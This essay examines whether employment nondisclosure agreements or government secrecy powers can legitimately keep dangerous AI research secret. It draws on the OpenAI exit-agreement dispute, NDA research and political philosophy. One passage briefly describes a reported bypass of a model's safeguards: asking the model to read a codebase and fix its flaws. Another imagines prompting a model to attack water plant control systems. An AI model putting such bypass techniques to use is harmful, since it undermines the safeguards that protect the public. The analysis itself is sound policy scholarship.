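# Employment contracts and state authority as grounds for keeping dangerous AI research secret

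## What are the two grounds for secrecy, and what would make either legitimate?

Some research on advanced artificial intelligence stays unpublished because the people who control it think others could use it to do harm. A researcher may have to keep such work secret on one of two grounds: she signed an agreement with her employer (contractual secrecy), or a government requires it by law or official decision, whether or not she agreed to anything (state secrecy). Physicists working on nuclear weapons and mathematicians working on codes faced both. AI differs in that private companies do most of the leading research, and their staff sign confidentiality terms when they take the job. The United States government added its own restrictions in 2026.

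### The same finding under a contract and under an order

Suppose a researcher at an AI company discovers a way to prompt a model to break into the control software of water treatment plants, and she wants to tell people outside the company. When she was hired, she signed a nondisclosure agreement, a contract promising not to reveal specified information, often for years after leaving the job. The company drafted it, and she could have turned the job down. If she speaks, the company can dismiss her and sue her, and she may lose shares or bonuses that depend on her silence. The company can also release her from the promise at any time without asking anyone.

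Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity (a stake in the company that he had already earned). He had refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Unlike the imagined researcher, who would lose money for breaking an existing promise, Kokotajlo stood to lose it for refusing to make a new one. In both cases, though, the company sets the penalty and can waive it.

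The duty of secrecy can also come from the government. *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets the government silence a private inventor. Suppose the researcher's company has applied for a patent on her technique. If the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publication might harm national security, he opens the file to the defence agencies, and each person who reads it signs a dated acknowledgement. If the head of one of those agencies concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent, whether or not the inventor agrees. An order lasts for at most a year, but the Commissioner renews it for another year each time the agency determines that the national interest still requires it. During a war or a declared national emergency, the order stays in force without renewal, and for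 some months afterwards.

Breaking such an order is an offence. The U.S. Code's *Penalty* section applies to anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention without authorisation, so it covers the researcher as well as the company that filed the application. The Commissioner may also treat the invention as abandoned, and the applicant then forfeits every claim against the United States based on it, including any claim for compensation for damage the secrecy order caused. If the two sides cannot fully settle a compensation claim, the agency may pay up to 75% of the sum it considers just.

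The Commissioner may lift the order once the agencies that asked for it report that disclosure would no longer do harm. The owner of the application may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. In many firms staff sign over their inventions to their employer, who then owns the application, so a researcher could be bound by the order with no right to appeal it herself. Her employer could release her from her contract but has no power to release her from the order. The statute has limited reach, since most of what AI researchers discover is never submitted for a patent. It is useful here because it specifies who decides, how long the secrecy lasts and what burden it places on whom.

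### Trade secrets, classification and clearance

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes steps to protect. It does not have to be dangerous. A soft drink recipe qualifies, and so does a cheaper way of training a harmless model. A nondisclosure agreement usually covers whatever the company treats as confidential, so a researcher with a dangerous finding has much the same duty under it as she would if the finding were valuable but harmless.

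When a government classifies information, it formally marks it so that only authorised people may see it. A security clearance is the government's decision that a particular person may be given such information. The stated reason for this secrecy is that disclosure would harm the country's security. Such harm may or may not coincide with harm to the public at home or to people abroad.

The two grounds mix in practice. A person who wants classified work applies for a clearance and accepts duties of silence in return, so state secrecy also involves a signed agreement. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mixes the grounds differently. It sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. It also invites companies to voluntarily give the government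 early access to their most capable models under nondisclosure terms, and it disclaims any power to make such a review compulsory. The testing process is kept secret by state authority, while the access terms resemble a contract in which the government promises confidentiality.

### Legitimacy and acceptance

People often go along with a secrecy rule, but that doesn't settle whether anyone had the right to impose it. Acceptance means that the people under a rule regard it as rightful and go along with it, while legitimacy is the moral standing of the rule or of whoever made it. The sociologist Max Weber used the word "legitimacy" to mean acceptance. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains, a regime is legitimate when people believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Most philosophers use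 the word for a standard that a regime can fail to meet even while everybody obeys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* makes the same distinction between morally legitimate authority and authority in a merely descriptive sense.

A dispute at Google DeepMind in Britain shows how hard it can be to tell whether employees accept a restriction. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, some researchers had signed contracts that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. In October 2026 a departing engineer, Sofia Liguori, mentioned the restriction in a BBC interview. Colleagues then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. If they had not known about it, their earlier silence is no evidence of whether they thought it rightful. One employee doubted that a court would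 enforce the clause and supposed it was meant to intimidate. Silence out of fear is not acceptance in the sense above either. Google then told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it dropped the post-employment part for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged.

Legitimacy is also different from getting the decision right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him, John Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust, because legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice. An agency with the right to decide may therefore suppress a harmless finding. A company may also be correct that a finding is dangerous but lack the standing to decide for everyone else.

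A rule of silence could be legitimate because the people under it agreed to it, or because it came from a democratic procedure that they share in. Joseph Raz offered a third basis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the normal justification thesis. An authority has a claim to a person's obedience if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by relying on her own judgement. The researcher already has a strong reason not to arm attackers. An agency that knows who is probing water systems may judge better than she can whether publication would arm them, and if so, she would do better to defer. Her company knows its model better than any agency does, but it also has a commercial interest in secrecy. An agency may have its own interest in secrecy, such as keeping the flaw for its own use. Whether an authority meets Raz's test therefore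 depends on facts about that authority, which the secrecy itself can make hard for her to learn.

A company may not need legitimacy at all. The Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* treats it as the standard for governing organisations, such as states, international agencies and municipalities. On one view, a confidentiality clause is a private bargain that must be lawful and reasonably fair but involves no claim to a right to rule anyone. The reply is that if such clauses let one firm decide what everyone else may learn about a danger to them, the firm holds a kind of power that people normally expect public bodies to justify.

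### Insiders and outsiders

Raz's test concerns the person who receives a directive, but secrecy also affects people who receive none. Insiders must keep the secret, while outsiders are kept from knowing it and may bear its risks. Secrecy needs to be justified to each group, because a reason that justifies it to one may not justify it to the other.

If the researcher complains of being silenced, it may be fair to reply that she promised silence in return for a salary. That reply doesn't justify the secrecy to a family that drinks the water from one of the plants, because they promised nothing and got nothing in return. Conversely, a secrecy law that an elected legislature passed after open debate gives the family, as citizens, some share in the decision, but it might still wrong the researcher if it punished her without a hearing. A family in another country neither signed the contract nor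 voted for the legislature.

Insiders sometimes argue on the public's behalf. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes a DeepMind employee who argued that "the public wants to know and deserves to know". That claim would stand even if every researcher were content with the contract.

The US government affected both groups at once on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and that the company had to disable the models for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and officials described the problem only verbally, according to the company's account as relayed in Aydoğan Ağlarcı's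 *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026). The order restricted access to the models but not speech, and Anthropic was free to dispute it in public, which it did the same day. This is only Anthropic's version of events, but employees and customers lost access for a reason they could not read.

### What counts as dangerous knowledge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to include the risk that a rival firm learns a company's methods. Bostrom calls this an intellectual property hazard and lists nondisclosure agreements among the tools that firms use against it. He states that he is not weighing the harms of information against its benefits, so calling a finding an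 information hazard identifies a risk but does not settle whether anyone should suppress the finding.

His distinctions between types of hazard are more useful for AI. A data hazard is specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone, such as using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a known possibility and so shows an adversary where to look. These types roughly match a simpler distinction between the recipe, the detail that would let someone cause harm, and the warning, the fact that a danger exists. Five kinds of AI knowledge can contain either.

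| Kind of knowledge | Recipe | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | The data and procedure that give a model a dangerous skill | A cheap way to give models that skill exists |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The file itself | The company guards the file badly, or a thief has a copy |
| Findings about capabilities | The prompts and tools that brought the skill out | The model has the skill |
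| Discovered vulnerabilities, in ordinary software or in a model's own safeguards | The location of the flaw and a working attack | A serious flaw exists in a given product |
| Records of incidents | Logs of each step that an AI system took | The system did something harmful and its operators noticed late |

The line is easy to draw for weights, because nobody can rebuild the file from the news that someone stole it. For vulnerabilities it shifts over time, since the recipe is close to harmless once the maker has repaired the flaw and users have installed the repair. Training methods are harder, because a method may be an idea that fits into one sentence. The Anthropic case comes close to this. Aydoğan Ağlarcı quotes the company's description of the bypass, which was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that description contains most of the technique. Anthropic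 evidently saw no harm in publishing it, and argued that other available models could do the same thing without any bypass.

A warning is not always safe to give. Bostrom observes that just showing something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. But he also notes that suppression is risky, because an adversary may infer from it that the secret is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. The researcher could perhaps tell the public that AI models now threaten water systems and leave out the prompt. Her contract or the order may forbid even that, depending on its wording, and anyone drafting it who fears embarrassment has a reason to prohibit the warning as well as the prompt.

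### Who agreed, who can leave, who can check, who can overrule

Four questions apply to both grounds, and each has to be put for insiders and outsiders separately.

The researcher and the company both agreed to the contract, on whatever terms she understood at the time. She did not agree to the secrecy order, so any consent to it has to come from the citizens whose legislature passed the statute. Philosophers disagree about how strongly a signature shows consent and about whether voting amounts to consent at all.

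A researcher can refuse the job or resign from it, though the promise of secrecy often outlasts the job, as the DeepMind clause did. Resigning does not release anyone from a state secrecy order. Outsiders may have no way to opt out, if the danger reaches them wherever they work and whichever company they buy from.

Checking whether the secrecy is warranted may mean seeing the secret itself, or only the rules that govern what stays secret. Outsiders in the United States had little access to either in late 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier agreements giving a government institute access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not released its framework for AI models, so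 outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Who can overrule a decision to keep research secret is a question of accountability, meaning a duty to explain the decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The power to impose consequences is the hardest of these conditions to meet. A company can reverse its own decision, and a court can refuse to enforce its contract. An appeal against a patent secrecy order goes from one part of the executive branch to another. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a small Commerce Department centre that assesses the safety of AI models and had stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August 2026, but the centre was still not publishing in November.

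## When does a signed secrecy agreement bind a researcher?

The usual defence of contractual secrecy is that a researcher who signs a nondisclosure agreement has made a promise and owes it to the company to keep it. A promise binds an adult who makes it freely, understands it and gets something in return. The researcher promises silence in exchange for a job, a salary and access to confidential work, and the company relies on that promise when it shows her unreleased models and results. If she publishes them, she keeps what she got from the agreement while the company bears the loss. On this view, she owes the company silence even if it is unwise or unkind, just as a borrower owes a debt whatever the lender's character.

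A signed secrecy agreement seems to bind a researcher in the ordinary case. Few people would deny that a researcher who takes a cheaper training method to a rival has wronged her old employer. But the argument that her signature binds her works only if she knew what she was promising, was able to refuse, and was paid for her silence. Philosophers have worked out what such conditions require mostly in arguments about the state, because anyone who thinks that consent obliges people to obey a government has to explain what counts as consent.

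### Promising to keep a secret before hearing it

Employees normally sign a secrecy agreement before the information it will cover exists. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, note that employers often require the signature as a condition of employment. The new hire therefore agrees to keep a whole category of information secret, and that category can be very wide. The three economists obtained an employment contract from the Weinstein Company, the film business co-chaired by Harvey Weinstein, whom many women accused of sexual assault. It covered any non-public information about the personal, social or business activities of the company, its executives and even its contractors.

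A promise to keep a category of information secret can be sound even when the person making it doesn't yet know what the category will include. Lawyers, doctors and priests promise to keep confidences they have not yet heard, and people could hardly confide in them otherwise. Some of these professions make an exception for deadly danger. The American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal a client's confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to protect that person, by giving a warning if necessary. The Catholic seal of confession has no such exception. Clients, patients and penitents can find out these rules before they speak.

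If a researcher's contract contains no exception of this kind, it is unclear whether her promise includes one anyway. One way to interpret a promise is to ask what the two sides would have said if somebody had raised the case at the time. Suppose the company's lawyer had explicitly asked her to agree never to tell anyone that a model could disable water plants and that the company meant to release it regardless. She would probably have balked, and the lawyer would probably not have wanted the request in writing. If so, the contract's general terms about confidential information don't cover that case.

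But a catastrophic danger is foreseeable at a company that builds advanced AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that his worst fear was that his industry would cause significant harm to the world, as Vox noted in its reporting on the company's contracts. Anyone who joined after that could expect to learn frightening things at work, and some people surely joined because they wanted to handle such things discreetly.

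Both points seem correct, but they concern different facts. A new hire can foresee that models will acquire dangerous skills. She has much less reason to expect that her managers will learn of a particular danger and then ignore it or misdescribe it in public. Her signature is decent evidence that she agreed to keep dangerous findings inside the company while the company dealt with them, but poor evidence that she agreed to stay silent if the company did nothing.

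### Locke's traveller and Hume's ship

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody is by nature subject to anyone else's rule, so only a person's own consent can put him under a government. He distinguished express consent from tacit consent. Express consent is a declaration that makes someone a permanent member of a commonwealth. People give tacit consent by using what a country offers, such as by owning land there, lodging for a week or travelling on the highway. Tacit consent lasts only as long as the use does, so a landowner who has consented only tacitly may sell his land and go elsewhere.

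A nondisclosure agreement is express consent, and like express consent in Locke's account, it still binds the researcher after she leaves. Working at a company and following its habits of discretion looks more like tacit consent, which would end with the job. On Locke's view, a company that wants former staff to stay silent therefore needs their express agreement to do so. Trade secret law imposes some duties on former staff even if they signed nothing, but those duties come from the law rather than from consent.

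In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume attacked the idea of tacit consent, which holds that people accept a state's authority by staying in its territory. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages does not choose his country by staying. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not accept the captain's authority by remaining on board when he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Hume was writing about tacit consent, but his example is also relevant to signed agreements, because the man might sign whatever the captain gave him to avoid drowning.

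Few AI researchers are in that position when they take a job, because their skills are scarce and several companies and universities want them. But refusing secrecy altogether is harder than refusing one employer. Sockin and colleagues cite a survey of 33,000 American workers and 1,800 firms in which 88% of firms used nondisclosure agreements for at least some staff. The agreements covered 57% of workers overall and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. HR Dive reports a lower figure, about 45% of workers, from research by Pennsylvania State University and the advocacy group Lift Our Voices. Both the 57% and 45% figures depend on what workers remember signing. A researcher who won't sign anything may have to give up work on the most advanced models, which only a few companies have the computing power to train. That is a real loss, but she could still earn a good living elsewhere.

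In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons turned Hume's complaint into a set of conditions for when silence counts as consent, as it may when the chairman of a meeting asks for objections and hears none. The person must know that her consent is in question, how to object, and when the time for objecting ends. She must have a definite and reasonable period in which to object. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not have extremely harmful consequences. Simmons concluded that very few citizens have consented to their governments in this sense.

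A researcher who signs a secrecy agreement has agreed explicitly, and she almost certainly knows that the company wants her agreement. How long she had to decide and what she would lose by refusing still matter, because they help show whether she agreed freely. She usually does when she is hired, since she can take the contract to a lawyer and would lose only a job she doesn't yet have. She may be less free to refuse when she leaves, because the company may already hold most of what she has earned.

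### Quitting the job and keeping the silence

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is about what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain to change it, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but often not what. The people who care most about quality, who are also the most likely to complain, tend to leave first. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad for years because the customers who might have complained had moved their goods to trucks.

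Hirschman also noticed that people cannot completely leave some things. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a town where most people attended the public one. Similarly, a researcher who resigns over a dangerous model still lives in the world into which the company releases it. He thought a person in this position has reason to stay and argue, or to resign in protest and keep fighting from outside.

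Secrecy terms interfere with resigning in protest. A researcher who quits is still bound by her promise of silence, so she cannot explain her resignation by describing what she saw. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she cannot even repeat criticism she read in a newspaper. The terms do not encourage people to complain internally either. Sockin and colleagues found that current employees, and those with short tenures, were less likely to speak out when nondisclosure agreements covered them. They infer that managers may lose information about what needs fixing in their own firms.

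Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, went further in *Private Government* (2017). On her definition, a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and back them with penalties. It is private to the people it governs if they have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. She argued that most American workplaces fit this description. She answered the usual defense of employers, that workers may quit, by pointing out that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. A ruler who might lose people may have a reason to behave better, but those who stay still aren't entitled to an explanation and can't reverse a decision. She also compared employment to the old law of marriage, under which a woman could refuse a husband but could not negotiate the terms, which put her property under his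 control.

The book included replies from other scholars. The economist Tyler Cowen thought that competition for workers restrains employers more than Anderson allowed. He argued that a worker who values freedom can look for a firm that offers more of it, perhaps at lower pay, and that some limits on what employees say protect their colleagues. The philosopher Niko Kolodny asked her why a boss's authority should trouble people as much as a state's, since workers can leave a firm more easily than a country and a democratic legislature already regulates employment.

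Cowen's reply is strongest for AI researchers. Anderson had poultry and warehouse workers in mind, whereas companies compete to hire people who can train large models, and a laboratory known for gagging its staff might lose recruits. But competition can only improve terms that applicants know about. It also serves the researcher's preferences, and she might happily trade her freedom to speak for higher pay. Outsiders can't offer her more to speak than the company pays for her silence because, as Sockin and colleagues point out, they can't price information they don't know exists.

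Kolodny's point about democratic regulation works for subjects that a legislature has taken up. Several American states have restricted the use of secrecy agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. But bills covering warnings about AI dangers that break no law were still pending in Congress in August 2026, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. Until such a law passes, Anderson seems to have the stronger argument about accountability. A researcher's right to leave gives the company a reason to treat her well, but it gives neither her nor the public any power over what the company conceals.

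### What the money was for

Whether money compensates a researcher for silence or punishes her for speaking depends on what she would have had if she refused. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats in a similar way. An offer would leave someone better off than she would be in the normal course of events, while a threat would leave her worse off if she refused. A company makes a departing researcher an offer if it adds $50,000 to her pay in exchange for signing a secrecy agreement, but it threatens her if it says she will lose $50,000 of last year's salary unless she signs.

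Shares are harder to classify than cash. Technology companies pay much of their staff's income in equity that vests on a schedule. If the company's stock isn't publicly traded, an employee has to wait for the company to arrange a sale, known as a tender offer, before she can sell even her vested equity. The company might therefore let her keep her shares but prevent her from turning them into cash.

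The exit agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign came to light in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams, mainly working on forecasting, resigned that April because he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more capable models. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces the wording, which barred disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party if they were made in a way reasonably calculated to harm the company's reputation. The clause had no end date, and signers could not even admit that the agreement existed.

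Kokotajlo refused. On 11 May he wrote online that the equity he thought he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at between $1.7 million and $2 million. AIWI quotes him as saying that he "wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future", though he had no particular revelation in mind and wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He also pointed out that he still owed the company confidentiality under what he had signed when he joined. His refusal therefore left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets.

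Vox published its first report on the agreements on 17 May. The reporter, Kelsey Piper, later recalled that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. On 18 May, Altman apologised publicly. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision for doing so. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

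Vox followed on 22 May with the documents. Under a termination letter signed by Kwon, departing staff had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, and those papers gave OpenAI wide power to cancel former employees' holdings or exclude them from sales. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another two weeks, a company representative replied that not signing could affect the equity and that this was true for everyone. Most people signed. One hired a lawyer instead and got a different warning, that he would be excluded from future tender offers. OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had not cancelled any equity.

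On 23 May the company backed down on most of this. OpenAI told former employees in a memo, which CNBC saw, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It released former staff from the clause unless the promise was mutual, an exception that Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) also records. Kwon apologised for the distress. On whether OpenAI would exclude people from tender offers, a spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price and that the company did not expect this to change.

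These agreements fail several of the tests above. Seven days is a short time in which to find a lawyer and decide about a lifelong promise. Kokotajlo, at least, stood to lose most of what his family owned if he refused. Because the agreement was itself secret, people joining OpenAI could not learn from former staff what they would face when they left. The payment is the weakest part. In the agreement that Vox examined, the employee received only equity that had already vested. Under the ordinary common-law rule, a court will enforce a promise only if something new is given in exchange, and handing over what is already owed does not count.

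OpenAI's lawyers might have answered that the incorporation papers made the equity conditional, so staff never owned it outright and being allowed to keep it was a real benefit. That argument would work only if employees had understood the condition while they were earning the shares. Vox reports that people in such companies generally assume vested equity is theirs, like salary already paid, and Altman said as much in his apology.

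The retreat left the confidentiality terms in force. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the accompanying press interviews contained few specific accusations, and suggested that these terms might be the reason. Releasing people from the ban on criticism probably still mattered. Fortune (2025) reports that in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to hear their view that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission, the sort of public criticism that the old clause prohibited.

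Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce those already signed. These concessions were all voluntary. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, pointed out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose such terms, and that any other AI company could still propose them.

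### What employees disclosed once the law allowed it

Nobody can directly count what secrecy agreements stop people from saying, so the evidence comes from changes in the law. Laws that took effect in California in January 2019, New Jersey in March 2019 and Illinois in January 2020 stopped employers from using contracts to hide certain unlawful conduct at work. California's law was the broadest. It covered any unlawful act in the workplace and applied to agreements that people had already signed, while New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. None of the three laws changed trade secret protection.

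Sockin and colleagues compared reviews that workers posted between January 2015 and June 2021 on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers from one to five stars. They didn't know which reviewers had signed an agreement, but they knew from the survey how common agreements were in each of fifteen industries. This let them combine three comparisons of ratings: before and after the laws, between industries with many agreements and those with few, and between the three states and the rest of the country. Comparing industries removes the effect of anything that affected a whole state equally, such as new harassment training, while comparing states removes the effect of anything that was happening to an industry across the country.

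The main estimate used about 3.7 million reviews. The laws lowered the average rating by 0.27 stars more in an industry where everybody had a secrecy agreement than in one where nobody did. About 60% of workers had one, so the average effect was 0.27 × 0.6, or about 0.16 stars. The average rating was about 3.5, so this was a fall of a little under 5%.

The final version, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr's *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) summarises its results, which are slightly larger than the 2022 draft's. Ratings fell by about 6%, mostly at firms whose ratings were already low. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the section for a firm's drawbacks and no more in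 the section for its advantages, as one would expect if the agreements had been holding back bad news in particular. In the draft, reviewers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, and there were signs that complaints to federal agencies about discrimination and workplace safety rose.

The economists think workers were reporting more, not that workplaces had suddenly become worse. That seems the most plausible reading, since the laws should if anything have discouraged bad behaviour. It's less certain how much of the change came from the agreements themselves, because the same laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, according to a later abstract of Sockin, Sojourner and Starr's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. The draft also attributes 20 to 30% of the effect on ratings and on hidden identities to news coverage of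 the issue. However, the effect could be larger for someone speaking under her own name, since Glassdoor reviewers are anonymous and so already have some protection.

Two other papers used state restrictions of this kind. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after the restrictions, the press published more articles about the affected firms, the articles became more negative, and share prices reacted to them more strongly. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that workplace safety also improved. If that holds up, employers had been using these agreements to hide problems they had left unfixed. The papers study much the same reforms, so they don't confirm each other fully independently.

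It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI research. The reviewers mostly described bosses and working conditions, the laws covered unlawful acts, and none of these economists measured silence about a dangerous technical finding. The research does establish fairly well that broad secrecy terms suppress information beyond trade secrets, and that they benefit badly run firms at the expense of well-run ones. A careless AI laboratory would probably benefit in the same way, because outsiders would find it harder to tell from a careful one.

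### Promises to conceal a serious wrong

A promise that meets every condition so far can still fail to bind because of what it requires. Locke held that people can't sell themselves into slavery, because they have no right to destroy their own lives and can't hand over by consent a power they don't have. Similarly, a researcher who already owes people downstream a warning that a dam is about to break can't cancel that duty by promising a third party that she will keep quiet. Hume's account of promises supports a similar conclusion. He thought that people have to keep their promises because society could not manage without the practice, and it is hard to see how society depends on promises to hide lethal dangers from it.

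Philosophers disagree about whether the promise still counts in such a case. Some hold that it was void from the start, so the researcher owes the company nothing. Others hold that it still counts but is outweighed by something more important. I think most people would find that the second view fits ordinary practice better, because it explains why she should behave differently from someone who never promised. She should raise the danger inside the company first if there is time, reveal no more than the warning needs, and accept that the company has grounds for complaint if she turns out to be wrong.

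Employers have a serious objection to either view. If a promise of secrecy lapses whenever the person who made it decides that silence is harmful, it gives employers very little assurance, and they can't safely show dangerous material to anyone. The difference between a recipe and a warning partly answers this objection. The researcher who knows how to attack water plants would have a duty to keep the method secret even if she had never signed anything, because publishing it would help people to kill. Her contract adds a legal penalty to that duty. The contract makes a much bigger moral difference when she wants to give a warning, which she might otherwise be free or even obliged to do, but the case for holding her to it is also weakest then. Part of the objection remains, because warnings can be mistaken and a false alarm can ruin a sound product, which is a reason to require good evidence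 from her before she speaks.

American judges may refuse to enforce a contract when a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in holding people to their word. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Co.* (1972), a surveying company had promised to keep its results confidential. It discovered that its client's oil well ran under a neighbour's land, and told the neighbour. The client sued, and a federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise because doing so would have helped to conceal a possible theft. Stanford Law School (2026) counts at least sixteen states whose legislatures have restricted secret settlements. Courts have treated promises made to the government differently, as in *Snepp v. United States* (1980).

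The English maxim that "there is no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity" comes from *Gartside v. Outram* (1856). The Court of Appeal went beyond wrongdoing in *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984). Two former employees had taken internal documents that cast doubt on a breath-testing machine the police were using to convict drivers. The manufacturer had not obviously broken any law, but the court let a newspaper use the documents because innocent people might have lost their licences. This case is closer to the position of an AI researcher whose employer may be doing something dangerous that no statute forbids. The three state laws would be of little use to an American researcher in that position, since they deal with unlawful or discriminatory treatment at work.

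A secrecy clause can also silence people even if no court would uphold it. Bullock and Arnold think a company that sued a genuine whistleblower might lose, but that the prospect of a lawsuit could still keep her quiet. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

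## When may a democratic state keep knowledge secret?

Unlike a company, a state can silence people who signed no agreement, and it can keep knowledge from millions of others without their knowing. In a democracy, officials work for these same people. The Leiden philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska, in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), describes citizens as principals and officials as their agents. Citizens give officials the power to make laws and policies, and officials owe them an account of how they use it.

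*Democratic Secrecy*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), sets out the dilemma that most later writers start from. Citizens can hold officials to account only if they know what the officials are doing and why. But they also want officials to do some things that work only in secret. Police can't infiltrate a gang if they announce where they are placing their officers, and if a treasury announces a devaluation a week ahead, traders will sell the currency before it happens. Thompson placed this conflict within democracy, rather than between democracy and another value such as security, because the same voters want the gang broken up and want to know what the police are doing.

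Secrecy also disables the ordinary ways of checking officials, as the political theorist Rahul Sagar argued in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007). Voters can't judge a record they haven't seen. Public opinion tends to follow a government that controls the facts, as a study of fifty years of American polling found for foreign affairs. In public debate, officials can appeal to evidence that nobody else may examine. When Attorney General Alberto Gonzales defended warrantless surveillance in January 2006, he said it had been extremely helpful against terrorism but that he could not give examples because the programme was classified. Sagar thinks that disbelieving all such claims doesn't work as a general answer, because people who allow their state any secrets have already accepted that some real evidence must stay hidden.

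### Kant's publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test is hypothetical. The official imagines declaring her principle to a rational public and considers what would follow, without having to publish anything. A principle that fails the test is unjust, but one that passes may still be unjust for other reasons.

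Kant's premise was that people have to hide a principle when declaring it would defeat their purpose or turn everyone against them, and that only an unjust principle could provoke such universal opposition. His example was a large state that wants to absorb a small one that divides its territory. If the large state announced this policy, small states would unite against it before it could act, which Kant took as a sign that the policy was illegitimate.

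Police raids seem to be a counterexample to Kant's test. If the police announce the date of a raid, the gangsters will hide, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The natural fix is to state the principle behind the raid more generally, because the police can openly declare that they raid gangs without notice. But Kant never said how general a principle should be, and almost any principle passes if it is vague enough. American agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. Similarly, an agency can't announce that it is using this reply to hide a particular document, but it can announce a rule allowing the reply whenever confirmation would do harm.

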